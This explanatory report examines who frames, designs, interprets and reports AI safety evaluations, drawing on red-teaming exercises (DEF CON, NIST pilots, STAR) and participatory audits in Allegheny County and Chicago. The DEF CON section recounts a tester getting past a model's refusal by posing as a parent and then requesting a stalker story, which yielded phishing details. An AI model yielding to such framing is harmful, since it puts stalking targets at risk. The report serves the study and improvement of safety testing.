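# Stakeholder involvement in designing and interpreting AI safety evaluations

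## What is decided in an AI safety evaluation, and who decides it?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or safeguards, and its purpose is to inform a decision. Usually the developer, the company that builds the system, decides whether to release it and with which protections. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

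Red-teaming is an evaluation method in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the term comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through cybersecurity. Testers typically learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly to do it, changing strategy as they go. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the next tester may have a better idea.

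An AI safety evaluation requires decisions about what to test, how to test it, what the results mean and what to publish. Today, the people who make these decisions mostly work for the developer. A stakeholder is a person or group with an interest in the system or its effects, such as users, workers, affected communities, companies and public bodies. Most stakeholders have no part in these decisions. Proposals to include them range from public testing events to standing committees that no single interest controls.

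### From the first question to the published report

Every evaluation involves four decisions: framing (which question the evaluators ask), design (how they try to answer it), interpretation (what they take the results to mean) and reporting (what they publish, and how). To see where these decisions require judgement, suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and wants to know whether its safeguards hold.

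Evaluators can't test whether a model's safeguards hold until someone decides which harms to test for and whom the safeguards should withstand, such as a bored teenager or a fraudster with a week to spare. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. A team that chooses to test whether a chatbot gives usable help to someone who wants to cheat people out of money is also choosing to leave out harassment, bad medical advice and every other harm. CSET calls red-teaming highly subjective for this reason. A company that organises an exercise is predicting what effects its model will have on the world, and that prediction shapes the choice of testers,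 the scenarios and what the company does with the results.

Next the team designs the test and writes 200 harmful prompts. It has to pick the language, choose between single messages and long conversations, and decide whether a partial answer counts as compliance. It also has to choose between human graders and a second AI model. The AI model is cheaper, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. In the invented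 case, engineers who write 200 one-line requests in English could easily miss how a swindler manipulates a pensioner over an afternoon of friendly messages.

The team then sends each of the 200 prompts once, and the chatbot complies with 6, or 3%. It also sends each prompt ten times and counts the prompt as a failure if the chatbot complies on any of the ten tries. The chatbot fails on 40 prompts, or 20%, under this second rule, and both figures are correct.

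One decision is which figure to headline. The 3% is the success rate for someone who asks once, while the 20% is the rate for someone who tries up to ten times. Since the question was about fraudsters, who can retry in seconds, a report that gave only the 3% would be accurate but misleading. Ten tries is also an arbitrary limit, and a hundred might well push the figure higher. If every prompt had the same independent 3% chance of success on each try, about 26% of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or some 53 prompts, would succeed at least once in ten tries. The team saw only 40. The gap may be due to chance, because six successes are a thin basis for the 3%. Or the model may be especially vulnerable to a minority of prompts and resist the rest, in which case the developer knows where to start repairs.

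Comparing this chatbot with other products can mislead if their rates are based on different numbers of tries. A rival with a published rate of 3% on one try looks far safer than this one at 20% on ten, though the two could be identical. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities like these, or on measurements that do not capture what they are meant to.

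No calculation on the 200 prompts can determine what compliance rate is acceptable. Over a million such requests, a 3% rate means 30,000 compliances. Nobody would delay a product over 30,000 rude limericks, but if the requests are for help with a pathogen, even one compliance may be too many. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates measurement, which assigns a number, from evaluation, which puts the number in context. It notes that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, rarely define what "adequate" performance would be for a given policy purpose. Whoever sets the acceptable rate is weighing harm to some people against benefit to others, and if they set it after seeing the results, they can place it just above the measured rate so that the model passes.

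Finally, the team decides what to report. It could publish both rates, one, or neither. It could also publish the 200 prompts, which would let other researchers check the work but would give fraudsters 40 that succeed. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be open about their intent and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker or contaminate later tests. Exactly how much to disclose is unsettled. UK AISI's list of open questions from an earlier discussion among evaluators included what to share and how flexible a report template should be.

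### What varied, and what has become standard since

Red-teaming exercises have differed widely in what was decided and who decided it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

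The six exercises ranged in purpose from a specific concern about national security to a broad search for "harmful" behaviour, and the broad kind was more common. Some teams consisted of hand-picked experts, others of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and in some cases language models were used to generate attacks on themselves. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. The short sessions affected the findings because some testers kept repeating the same kind of attack that worked quickly, and harder areas may have gone untested. The organisers of only three exercises published examples of harmful output. One released a full set of 38,961 attacks, but none disclosed the complete cost.

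Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by whether people broadly agree that the risk studied is a risk. They do for leaks of private data, but not for hate speech, which people define in many ways. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with contested risks, 19 only with agreed ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. So in most of this research, framing the test involved someone's value judgment about what counts as harm, made before testing began.

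All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. These cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do with a bad result now, because the sample is small, companies chose which cases to describe, and the models date from 2023 or before.

Standards bodies have since produced some guidance on testing. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 still agreed that red-teaming had no best practices. In November 2025, ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which gives requirements and guidance for testing AI systems in general. The companion document on red-teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is catalogued as a project with a stage date of April 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark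 tests, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The NAAIMES guidance followed in July 2026. It covers the purpose of the test, the choice of benchmark, the protocol, and running and debugging the code, but not red-teaming or the interpretation of results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose when reporting chemical and biological tests. Standardisation has therefore gone furthest in design. For framing, the NAAIMES guidance calls for a well-defined question but does not specify which one, and no document in this group provides a way to judge whether the invented chatbot's 20% is too high.

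### Who takes each decision today

The developer makes most of the decisions in an AI safety evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the protections around it. Third parties can confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate", and the developer largely judges what is appropriate. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in which she said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

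A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's systems or checks its safety claims. It can take over much of the design and interpretation of an evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, states in its published terms of work that it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and text of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove unfavourable results.

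These are SecureBio's own commitments, and they cannot guarantee everything an evaluator needs. NPR reports that before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess it. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions that SecureBio helped to write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The release schedule therefore determined part of the evaluation's design before SecureBio could. Money is a further complication, because evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as a California legislator points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some evaluators now also work inside a developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

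Government institutes make more of the decisions when they build their own tests. Britain's institute designs and runs evaluations to inform governments, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Other arrangements divide the work. Under an agreement between the testing company Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute, the government could create benchmarks, Scale AI would run them, and the developer would choose whether the institute saw the results. More recently, the US standards agency launched a programme that tests models on data previously withheld from them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

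The developer still decides whether to release the model, after repeated rounds of testing and fixes. In September 2026, NPR could not point to any law that required third-party evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers but does not require it.

### Having a say, and speaking for someone

Outsiders can take part in an evaluation as testers, advisers or decision-makers, and their influence ranges from none to a great deal. Testers produce data. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency, NIST, held in autumn 2024, in which US residents tried to make three language models break their rules. Advisers give opinions that someone else is free to ignore. Civil rights groups were advisers when they submitted National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated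 Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), because NIST kept control of the guidance's text. Decision-makers must agree before a question, a threshold or a published text is final.

In the fraud example, a tester might write the prompt that works on the seventh try, and an adviser might recommend counting ten tries, but only a decision-maker can put 20% on the front page. If the company publishes the 3% figure over the outsiders' objections, they were advisers, whatever their title. For committees, participatory evaluation means that stakeholders share in making at least one of the four decisions, beyond supplying data. By that definition, a panel of eight people that sets the threshold qualifies, while a public event with thousands of testers may not.

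How much say outsiders have is separate from whom they speak for. Technical independence means that an evaluator can choose its methods and state its findings free of the developer's control. Representation means that the people whom a system affects have someone in the process who speaks for them and answers to them. An evaluator can be fully independent and represent no affected group. SecureBio's terms protect its independence in some detail. They give outside groups a role at one point, where SecureBio may consult people from academia, civil society and government about what is too dangerous to publish. (With pandemics the affected group is more or less everybody, which makes it hard to say what representation would even look like.)

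The distinction between framing and measurement has begun to matter politically. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties bear more on framing, because an evaluator's view of which risks deserve attention decides which ones get tested. They would not make a measurement wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even a fully independent auditor working under that law could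 fail to test what job applicants would want to know.

Stakeholders who are represented in an evaluation but lack technical independence may be unable to check its results. A pensioners' association might know better than any laboratory how swindlers win an old person's trust, and could rightly insist that the chatbot's tests include long conversations. But if it had no access to the raw results, or no one who knew to ask how many attempts each figure was based on, it would have to accept the developer's 3% without checking it.

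## What can outsiders add to the quality of an evaluation?

The usual argument for involving the pensioners' association is fairness, because its members will lose money if the chatbot helps fraudsters. That argument holds even if their involvement doesn't improve the test, or makes it slightly worse. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue separately that involvement can make the results more accurate. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price runs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights violations. They are mainly interested in lived-experience experts, people whose relevant knowledge comes from being affected by a system or problem rather than from a credential.

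In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price writes that many scientists and AI developers think involving affected communities is probably right but fear that it will degrade the science. She and Matias answer this fear by reviewing research on participatory science, case studies from healthcare, and their own projects. Two of those projects, on a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania and on police complaints in Chicago, have enough of a public record for others to check their answer.

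### Five stages where outsiders might correct an error

Matias and Price divide a quantitative evaluation into five parts: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation. In medicine, equipoise means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. According to HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, Matias and Price use the word for a social condition in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. Without that commitment, even a technically sound evaluation may settle nothing. If the developer and the pensioners' association agree before testing to count ten tries and to treat any rate above 5% as a failure, both have reason to accept that the chatbot's 20% is a failure. If the developer picks the rule afterwards, the association has good reason to dismiss the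 result.

An evaluation goes wrong when it measures something other than what the evaluators care about. HRDAG gives the example of a hospital that adopts an AI system to improve patients' health. Evaluators may measure healthcare costs instead, since costs are easy to track. But costs also fall when patients stop coming or doctors don't order important screening tests, which patients and nurses would be likely to notice.

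People who live or work with a system help explain why it produces a given output. For example, engineers may know that a chatbot failed on 40 prompts, but someone who has lost money to a scam might notice that most of those prompts involve a family emergency. This would only be a possible explanation for the failures, and the team would need to test it with new prompts.

Inference is the step from the data to a general claim or prediction, and it fails when the data leave people out or when a record doesn't mean what the analyst assumes. For instance, a county database that contains only publicly funded mental-health care makes families who pay for private treatment look healthier than they are. Interpretation is deciding what the findings mean and what to do about them. Matias and Price acknowledge that evaluations "may not resolve disputes entirely", but say negotiations can start from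 a more accurate account of the system.

The five stages cover framing, design and interpretation but not reporting, so an outsider could contribute at every stage and still have no say in what the developer publishes.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener must decide whether to send an investigator. The tool uses county records on the people in the report, including jail and juvenile probation records, to predict each child's chance of court-ordered removal from home within two years. It converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20, each covering about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. At the time of the audit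 described below, the county labeled a household "high risk" if it had a score of 18 or more and a child under 16, and investigated unless a supervisor overrode the default.

According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), the US Justice Department became concerned that the family screening tool was disproportionately flagging parents with disabilities. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, took up the matter and asked HRDAG to help analyse the tool. The county supplied its records and the model's weights.

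The tool's developers had reported its accuracy mainly as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom the authorities later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom they did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The auditors obtained 0.739 for the version they studied. But the developers generally calculated the AUC child by child, while screeners saw one result per household.

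ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* illustrates the difference with an invented family. Three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns the five-year-old. Because the household is given its highest child's score, the teenager makes the whole household "high risk". Taking the maximum also raises scores in general. An only child would have a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, but if siblings' scores were independent, a family of three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) that at least one child did. Siblings share much of their data, so the real effect is probably smaller.

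The auditors measured performance in six ways, varying the score (the child's own, the household maximum, the alleged victim's or the label) and the outcome (removal of that child or of any child in the report). The tool often performed best when they measured it as the county had. When they measured it in ways closer to how screeners used it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and wider racial gaps. At the level of individual children, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. With household labels, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. The number of children in a household did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size.

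Calculating the AUC separately for each race only shows whether the tool ranks Black children correctly against other Black children, and non-Black children against each other. A tool could do both well and still score Black children who stay at home above non-Black children whom the authorities remove. The auditors therefore used a measure that compares children across groups, and it suggested significantly worse performance for Black people.

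They also retrained the model without some of its most contested data. Juvenile probation records appeared in 27% of reports on Black households and 9% of other reports, but removing them lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every record of having "ever" been in the jail, on probation or eligible for public benefits had the same effect. People whose data were otherwise identical scored up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) presents this part of the dispute as a conflict between predictive accuracy, which the developers appealed to, and values that other people contest. By the auditors' figures, leaving those data out would have reduced accuracy very little.

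HRDAG cites the audit as an example of public involvement helping to correct bias. But the ACLU describes the method as statistical analysis of county data and a review of documents, not as work with families. The audit takes families' concerns and call screeners' doubts mainly from earlier research. The case is good evidence for giving data to outside analysts who start from a different question, but much weaker evidence for the value of lived experience, because a statistician could have calculated all of these figures without any contact with social workers.

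Outsiders' access to information mattered at least as much as the question they asked. Another group of outside researchers had studied racial disparities in the same tool's use, and in April 2022 county staff told them that the county internally used a different dataset and prepared it differently. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) recounts that the county then sent data with two variables the researchers had lacked, and they had to redo part of their work. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none by publication.

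More recent evidence favours the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared almost 80,000 neglect reports from before and after its introduction. Without the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation for a Black child than for a white child. With it, that gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three authors built the tool, which they disclose. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes in the county, although they found no sign that the racial gap was already closing. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, suggests a similar effect for low-risk children, but its estimates are imprecise because the sample included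 only 170 Black children.

These findings are compatible with the audit because the two made different comparisons. The ACLU compared Black with non-Black households under the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with unaided screeners. A tool can label more Black households "high risk" and still leave a narrower gap than screeners did alone. The high-risk rule seems to have narrowed the gap partly by sending investigators to white families whom screeners would previously have passed over. The 2026 study is more relevant to a county deciding whether to use the tool at all, and the audit is more relevant to one choosing between this tool and a better version of it.

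Both studies also use removals as an outcome, but a removal is a decision by the authorities that may or may not have been right. When a child is removed soon after a screener dismissed a report, Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the removal as a sign that the child had been in serious danger. The auditors raise a general objection that the tool can influence the removals its developers measure it against. Parents and former foster children could say a lot about when removal is a poor measure of danger, and their experience would be more useful here than in the arithmetic. Outsiders' claims need checking as well. HRDAG's 2023 account lists race among the factors behind the score, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues state that race is not a predictor.

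### The Chicago police complaints

In Chicago, members of the public did the measuring themselves. For a long time, the police had released only their own summaries of what misconduct complaints were about. HRDAG reports that the Invisible Institute, a local journalism nonprofit, won lawsuits in 2014 and 2020 that gave it decades of the complaints themselves.

Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches* describes how more than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months to read the original accounts. They labelled more than 4,000 of the project's 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015, and data scientists from the institute and HRDAG used the labels to train a model to sort the rest. The labels, listed in HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021), included "sexual violation", "home invasion", "neglect" and "policing parents and children".

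The police had often given a routine label, such as an inappropriate search, to incidents that volunteers read as sexual assault or rape. Counts based on the official categories would therefore have understated sexual misconduct. A better algorithm would not have helped, because a model trained on the police labels would have learned to reproduce them. This is a measurement error in Matias and Price's sense, and people found it by reading what complainants had written.

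Volunteers also found a pattern that the project had not set out to study, in which people complained that the police had done little about a missing relative. The reporters Sarah Conway and trina reynolds-tyler, who led the data work, followed this up. According to the entry text in Online Journalism Awards' *Missing in Chicago*, they started with 54 complaints that the model had identified and substantiated nearly all the types of allegation in them. Their investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize, is a useful check on the volunteers because it tested the pattern against evidence from outside the complaint files.

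The relabelling has some further support. ProPublica and the Invisible Institute later reviewed more than 300 sexual misconduct complaints spanning a decade and found more than a dozen officers with several allegations each. Invisible Institute's *Accusation Dismissed* credits the volunteer project with first showing that such claims were mislabelled and under-reported. The police department declined an interview but said it takes all allegations of sexual assault seriously. A corrected label shows what a complainant alleged but does not prove that it happened.

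Chicago supports the scientific case better than Allegheny does, because two groups classified the same complaints and others can check both classifications against the text. But the volunteers differed from the police in at least three ways: they used different categories, they had no stake in the department's reputation, and some knew the neighbourhoods. Paid coders from another city might have found most of the mislabelled assaults if they had been given the volunteers' categories. Local knowledge seems more likely to have mattered for the missing-persons complaints, where somebody had to recognise a pattern before there was a category for it.

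### When people disagree about what is unsafe

A reader can check an interpretation of a police complaint against its text, but there may be no such check when a rater judges whether a chatbot's joke about immigrants is unsafe. The DICES dataset, which Google researchers and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to record disagreement among raters instead of averaging it away. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset lists every vote alongside the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity.

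The mix of raters can change an evaluation's result. Suppose 10% of raters in one group call a reply unsafe, while 40% in a second group do. If the first group makes up 80% of the raters and the second makes up 20%, the pooled rate is 16%. If the groups are the same size, it is 25%. A majority vote would record the reply as "safe" in both cases, without showing that the groups differed.

Part of the problem is validity. If the developer reports 16% as the view of its users, but half of its users belong to the second group, the figure is wrong because the raters don't represent the users. Recruiting different raters corrects this. The rest depends on why the groups differ. Members of the second group may know that a phrase is a threat when others read it as harmless. Or everybody may understand the reply equally well, but the second group may tolerate less. More raters cannot settle that kind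 of disagreement, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining divided ratings. Asking raters for their reasons as well as their ratings would help to distinguish the two situations.

### Better measurement, or different values?

The objection that involvement only replaces the developer's values with somebody else's is mostly wrong for the Chicago labels, since "inappropriate search" was a poor description of an alleged rape whatever one thinks of the police. The objection is closer to the truth for parts of the Allegheny dispute. The mismatch between scoring children and labelling households is a flaw that the county's own statisticians should care about, but whether a parent's old jail record should count against the family is a moral question even if the record predicts something. The ACLU auditors openly call such design choices policy decisions and decline to say what result on any metric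 would be acceptable.

Neither case compares an evaluation with participants to an otherwise identical one without them, though Chicago comes nearest. Matias and Price also drew on projects they knew as insiders, and people tend to write up the collaborations that worked. Price's title, *The Data are Clear*, is too strong for this evidence. A fairer test would give two teams the same model, budget and deadline, include affected people on only one team, and plant some known flaws. Researchers could then count the flaws each team found and the false alarms it raised.

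Matias and Price address four common worries about participatory methods: whether the findings generalise, whether they are too subjective, whether they are reliable, and whether the work is practical. The Chicago case partly addresses each. The model extended the volunteers' reading from 4,000 complaints to a much larger set, which turns local observations into counts but would also repeat the volunteers' mistakes. The volunteers' labels were subjective, but the police labels also reflected somebody's judgement, and HRDAG describes the process as replicable and auditable, which should let critics challenge individual labels.

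Lived experience helps less when the question is narrow and technical. For example, having been a victim of hacking doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can find a certain kind of flaw in a program, so security engineers are the people to ask. A hospital's IT staff might still help frame the question, since they know which old machines nobody has updated and what would stop working if one failed. Nobody has lived experience of some of the gravest risks, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

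The practical worry is the hardest to answer for AI safety evaluations. The Chicago volunteers worked for five months, while SecureBio had four business days to assess Astra before its release. Affected people could do much of their work in advance by writing categories and scenarios that evaluators reuse across models. If the pensioners explained this year how swindlers win trust, evaluators could have long conversations based on their account ready for the next chatbot. The pensioners would still need time to interpret the new results.

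## How do the public and affected groups take part in red-teaming?

In a public red-teaming exercise, participants produce the evidence themselves by talking to a chatbot until it does something it shouldn't, whereas the Chicago volunteers worked on complaints that other people had already written. Participants usually have a lot of freedom in how they attack the system, but little influence over which harms they look for or what the developer does with their findings.

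Public red-teaming became widely known in 2023, when the White House announced that leading developers would let visitors to DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, test their models. Organisers have since run public exercises online and in several countries, and some researchers have recruited testers from groups that a model might insult or misrepresent.

### From recruitment to hand-over

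*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* is a 2025 report by Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helped to host the DEF CON event. In it, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify four steps in most red-teaming exercises. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. Before the first step, someone has already picked the models to test and usually the harms to look for, typically without asking the participants.

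Recruitment determines whose knowledge a red-teaming exercise can use. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) describes hundreds of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, queuing for a turn on one of 156 computers. Recruiting this way reaches people who attend such conferences. Researchers who need people with a particular experience have to look for them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied prejudice against graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. They advertised on online forums for students and professionals, asked applicants how the stereotype had affected them, and selected 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest.

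Testers then receive a briefing that tells them what counts as a success. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers. Some instructions amounted to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. The researchers then ran simulations with AI agents as the attackers, and found that changing only the instructions changed how often attacks succeeded. The effect on people may be larger or smaller. They conclude that instructions limit which harms testers can find, and that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions. For example, if the briefing for the invented chatbot mentions only fraud, few testers will try to get dangerous medical advice out of it.

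Testers have the most freedom during the attack itself. At DEF CON they worked from a list of tasks, such as getting a model to claim to be human, spread misinformation, do bad maths or repeat a stereotype. A participant called Claire wanted a model to explain how to follow somebody secretly. She asked for personal safety tips and then posed as a worried parent, but got only generic advice and a lecture about privacy. When she asked for a story about a stalker, one model gave her little, but another described how a man used a phishing attack to get a woman's schedule. She submitted that conversation for grading. Claire chose her tactics and which conversation to submit, but other people set the task and its value in points, and graded the result.

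Points affect what testers do. Each DEF CON challenge was worth 20 to 50 points, depending on difficulty, and participants had 50 minutes to score as many points as they could. The winner completed 21 challenges for 510 points, an average of about 24, so most must have been among the easier ones. Choosing easy challenges is a sensible way to win a contest, but a developer would probably learn more from one difficult attack than from several easy ones.

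A red-teaming event can produce more conversations than its organisers can read. One competition organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a single contest had produced more than two million interactions, and that hiring people to review them was infeasible. Organisers of events that large need software to sort the results, using a definition of harm that the testers didn't write. The developer then receives the findings and decides what to fix. Participants could help with the sorting or comment on a draft report, but the published accounts of DEF CON and the pilots that followed it mention neither.

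### DEF CON and its successors

Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models to the 2023 event. The organisers gave the models code names so that testers wouldn't know whose they were attacking. They hosted 2,200 sessions in two and a half days, some with repeat testers. This amounted to at most about 1,830 hours of testing across eight models and a long list of harms. The organisers and companies planned to publish their findings in February 2024, six months after the event, when a developer could easily have changed or replaced its model.

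Humane Intelligence, which had a leading part in organising DEF CON's exercise, ran three pilots with government partners in late 2024, which its staff and partners describe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The exercise with NIST was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant invent facts or produce nonsensical plans, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Some of these failures, such as revealing spoilers, would do little harm, which suggests that the aim was to try out the method as much as to find serious dangers.

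The second pilot, held at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, tested systems from four companies or groups that had applied to take part. Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST exercise. The organisers said the team still had a broad mix of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. But selecting by score favours people who are good at breaking models, and they may not be the people a model harms.

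Besides having the CAMLIS testers carry out attacks, the organisers asked them to assess whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful framework for red-teaming. This made the testers advisers on how to frame future tests, though the organisers had already picked six risk categories for the current one.

For the third pilot, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, to test models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Such an exercise is useful because translating an English test doesn't make it fit another culture. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said that a chatbot answering "that's a good question" sounds normal in English but odd in Korean. Another interviewee had asked a model in English and Chinese whether long use of a phone harms the eyes. The English answer was harsh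 and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on, so a tester who knew only one of the languages would have missed half of the problem.

The organisers say that their approach is "capable of delivering meaningful results". Their short paper describes the three designs but gives no count of successful attacks and no list of changes that the model owners made. The best evidence of an effect comes from Singapore, where the organisers report that the data proved useful for building new benchmarks and that the government is pursuing further work. Such benchmarks can be run again on later models without the volunteers.

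A commercial version of public red-teaming now runs more or less continuously. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a report in Forbes' Bosnian edition, about 15,000 security specialists use the Arena, a platform owned by the American company Gray Swan. They attack models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, sometimes before release. This gives developers far more attackers than a conference could, but they come from a narrower professional group than the NIST exercise invited.

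### STAR: assigned attacks and matched judges

Testers who can choose what to attack tend to return to familiar weaknesses. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by giving every tester a different assignment. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested one of the company's models in January 2024.

A computer program filled in each assignment from a template with up to five parts:

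- a rule for the chatbot to break, such as a ban on promoting hatred
- how aggressively to attack, from low to high
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester could choose freely
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group for the chatbot to target

The program picked the combinations at random, so the assignments covered the area more evenly than if testers had chosen their own. In total, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with the chatbot. Two annotators then read each conversation, rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. For attacks on a demographic group, the annotators usually belonged to that group. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

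If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, such as one annotator saying the chatbot "definitely" broke the rule and the other saying it "probably" didn't, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings and explanations, whereas a majority vote would have discarded the minority's reasons.

Arbitrators usually found something to agree with on both sides. They discussed, for example, whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it, and whether bull riding is a dangerous activity. Agreement across all annotators was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, which a developer can fix after reading the explanations. The arbitrators could only apply the rules Google had written, which the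 paper doesn't disclose in full.

**Did the assignments improve coverage?** Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of up to 4,000 conversations from STAR, DEF CON, an earlier Anthropic exercise and real users' complaints into 20 topics. About 42% of the STAR sample fell under gender bias and racism, in line with its instructions. The researchers present the DEF CON and Anthropic exercises as more open-ended, but say they also clustered around certain topics, so the extra freedom didn't broaden coverage. This comparison is a little unfair to DEF CON, whose testers also had set tasks. One task was to elicit bad maths, and DEF CON supplied 359 of the 437 conversations about maths across all four samples. It is safer to conclude that the tasks shaped which topics testers covered in both kinds of exercise.

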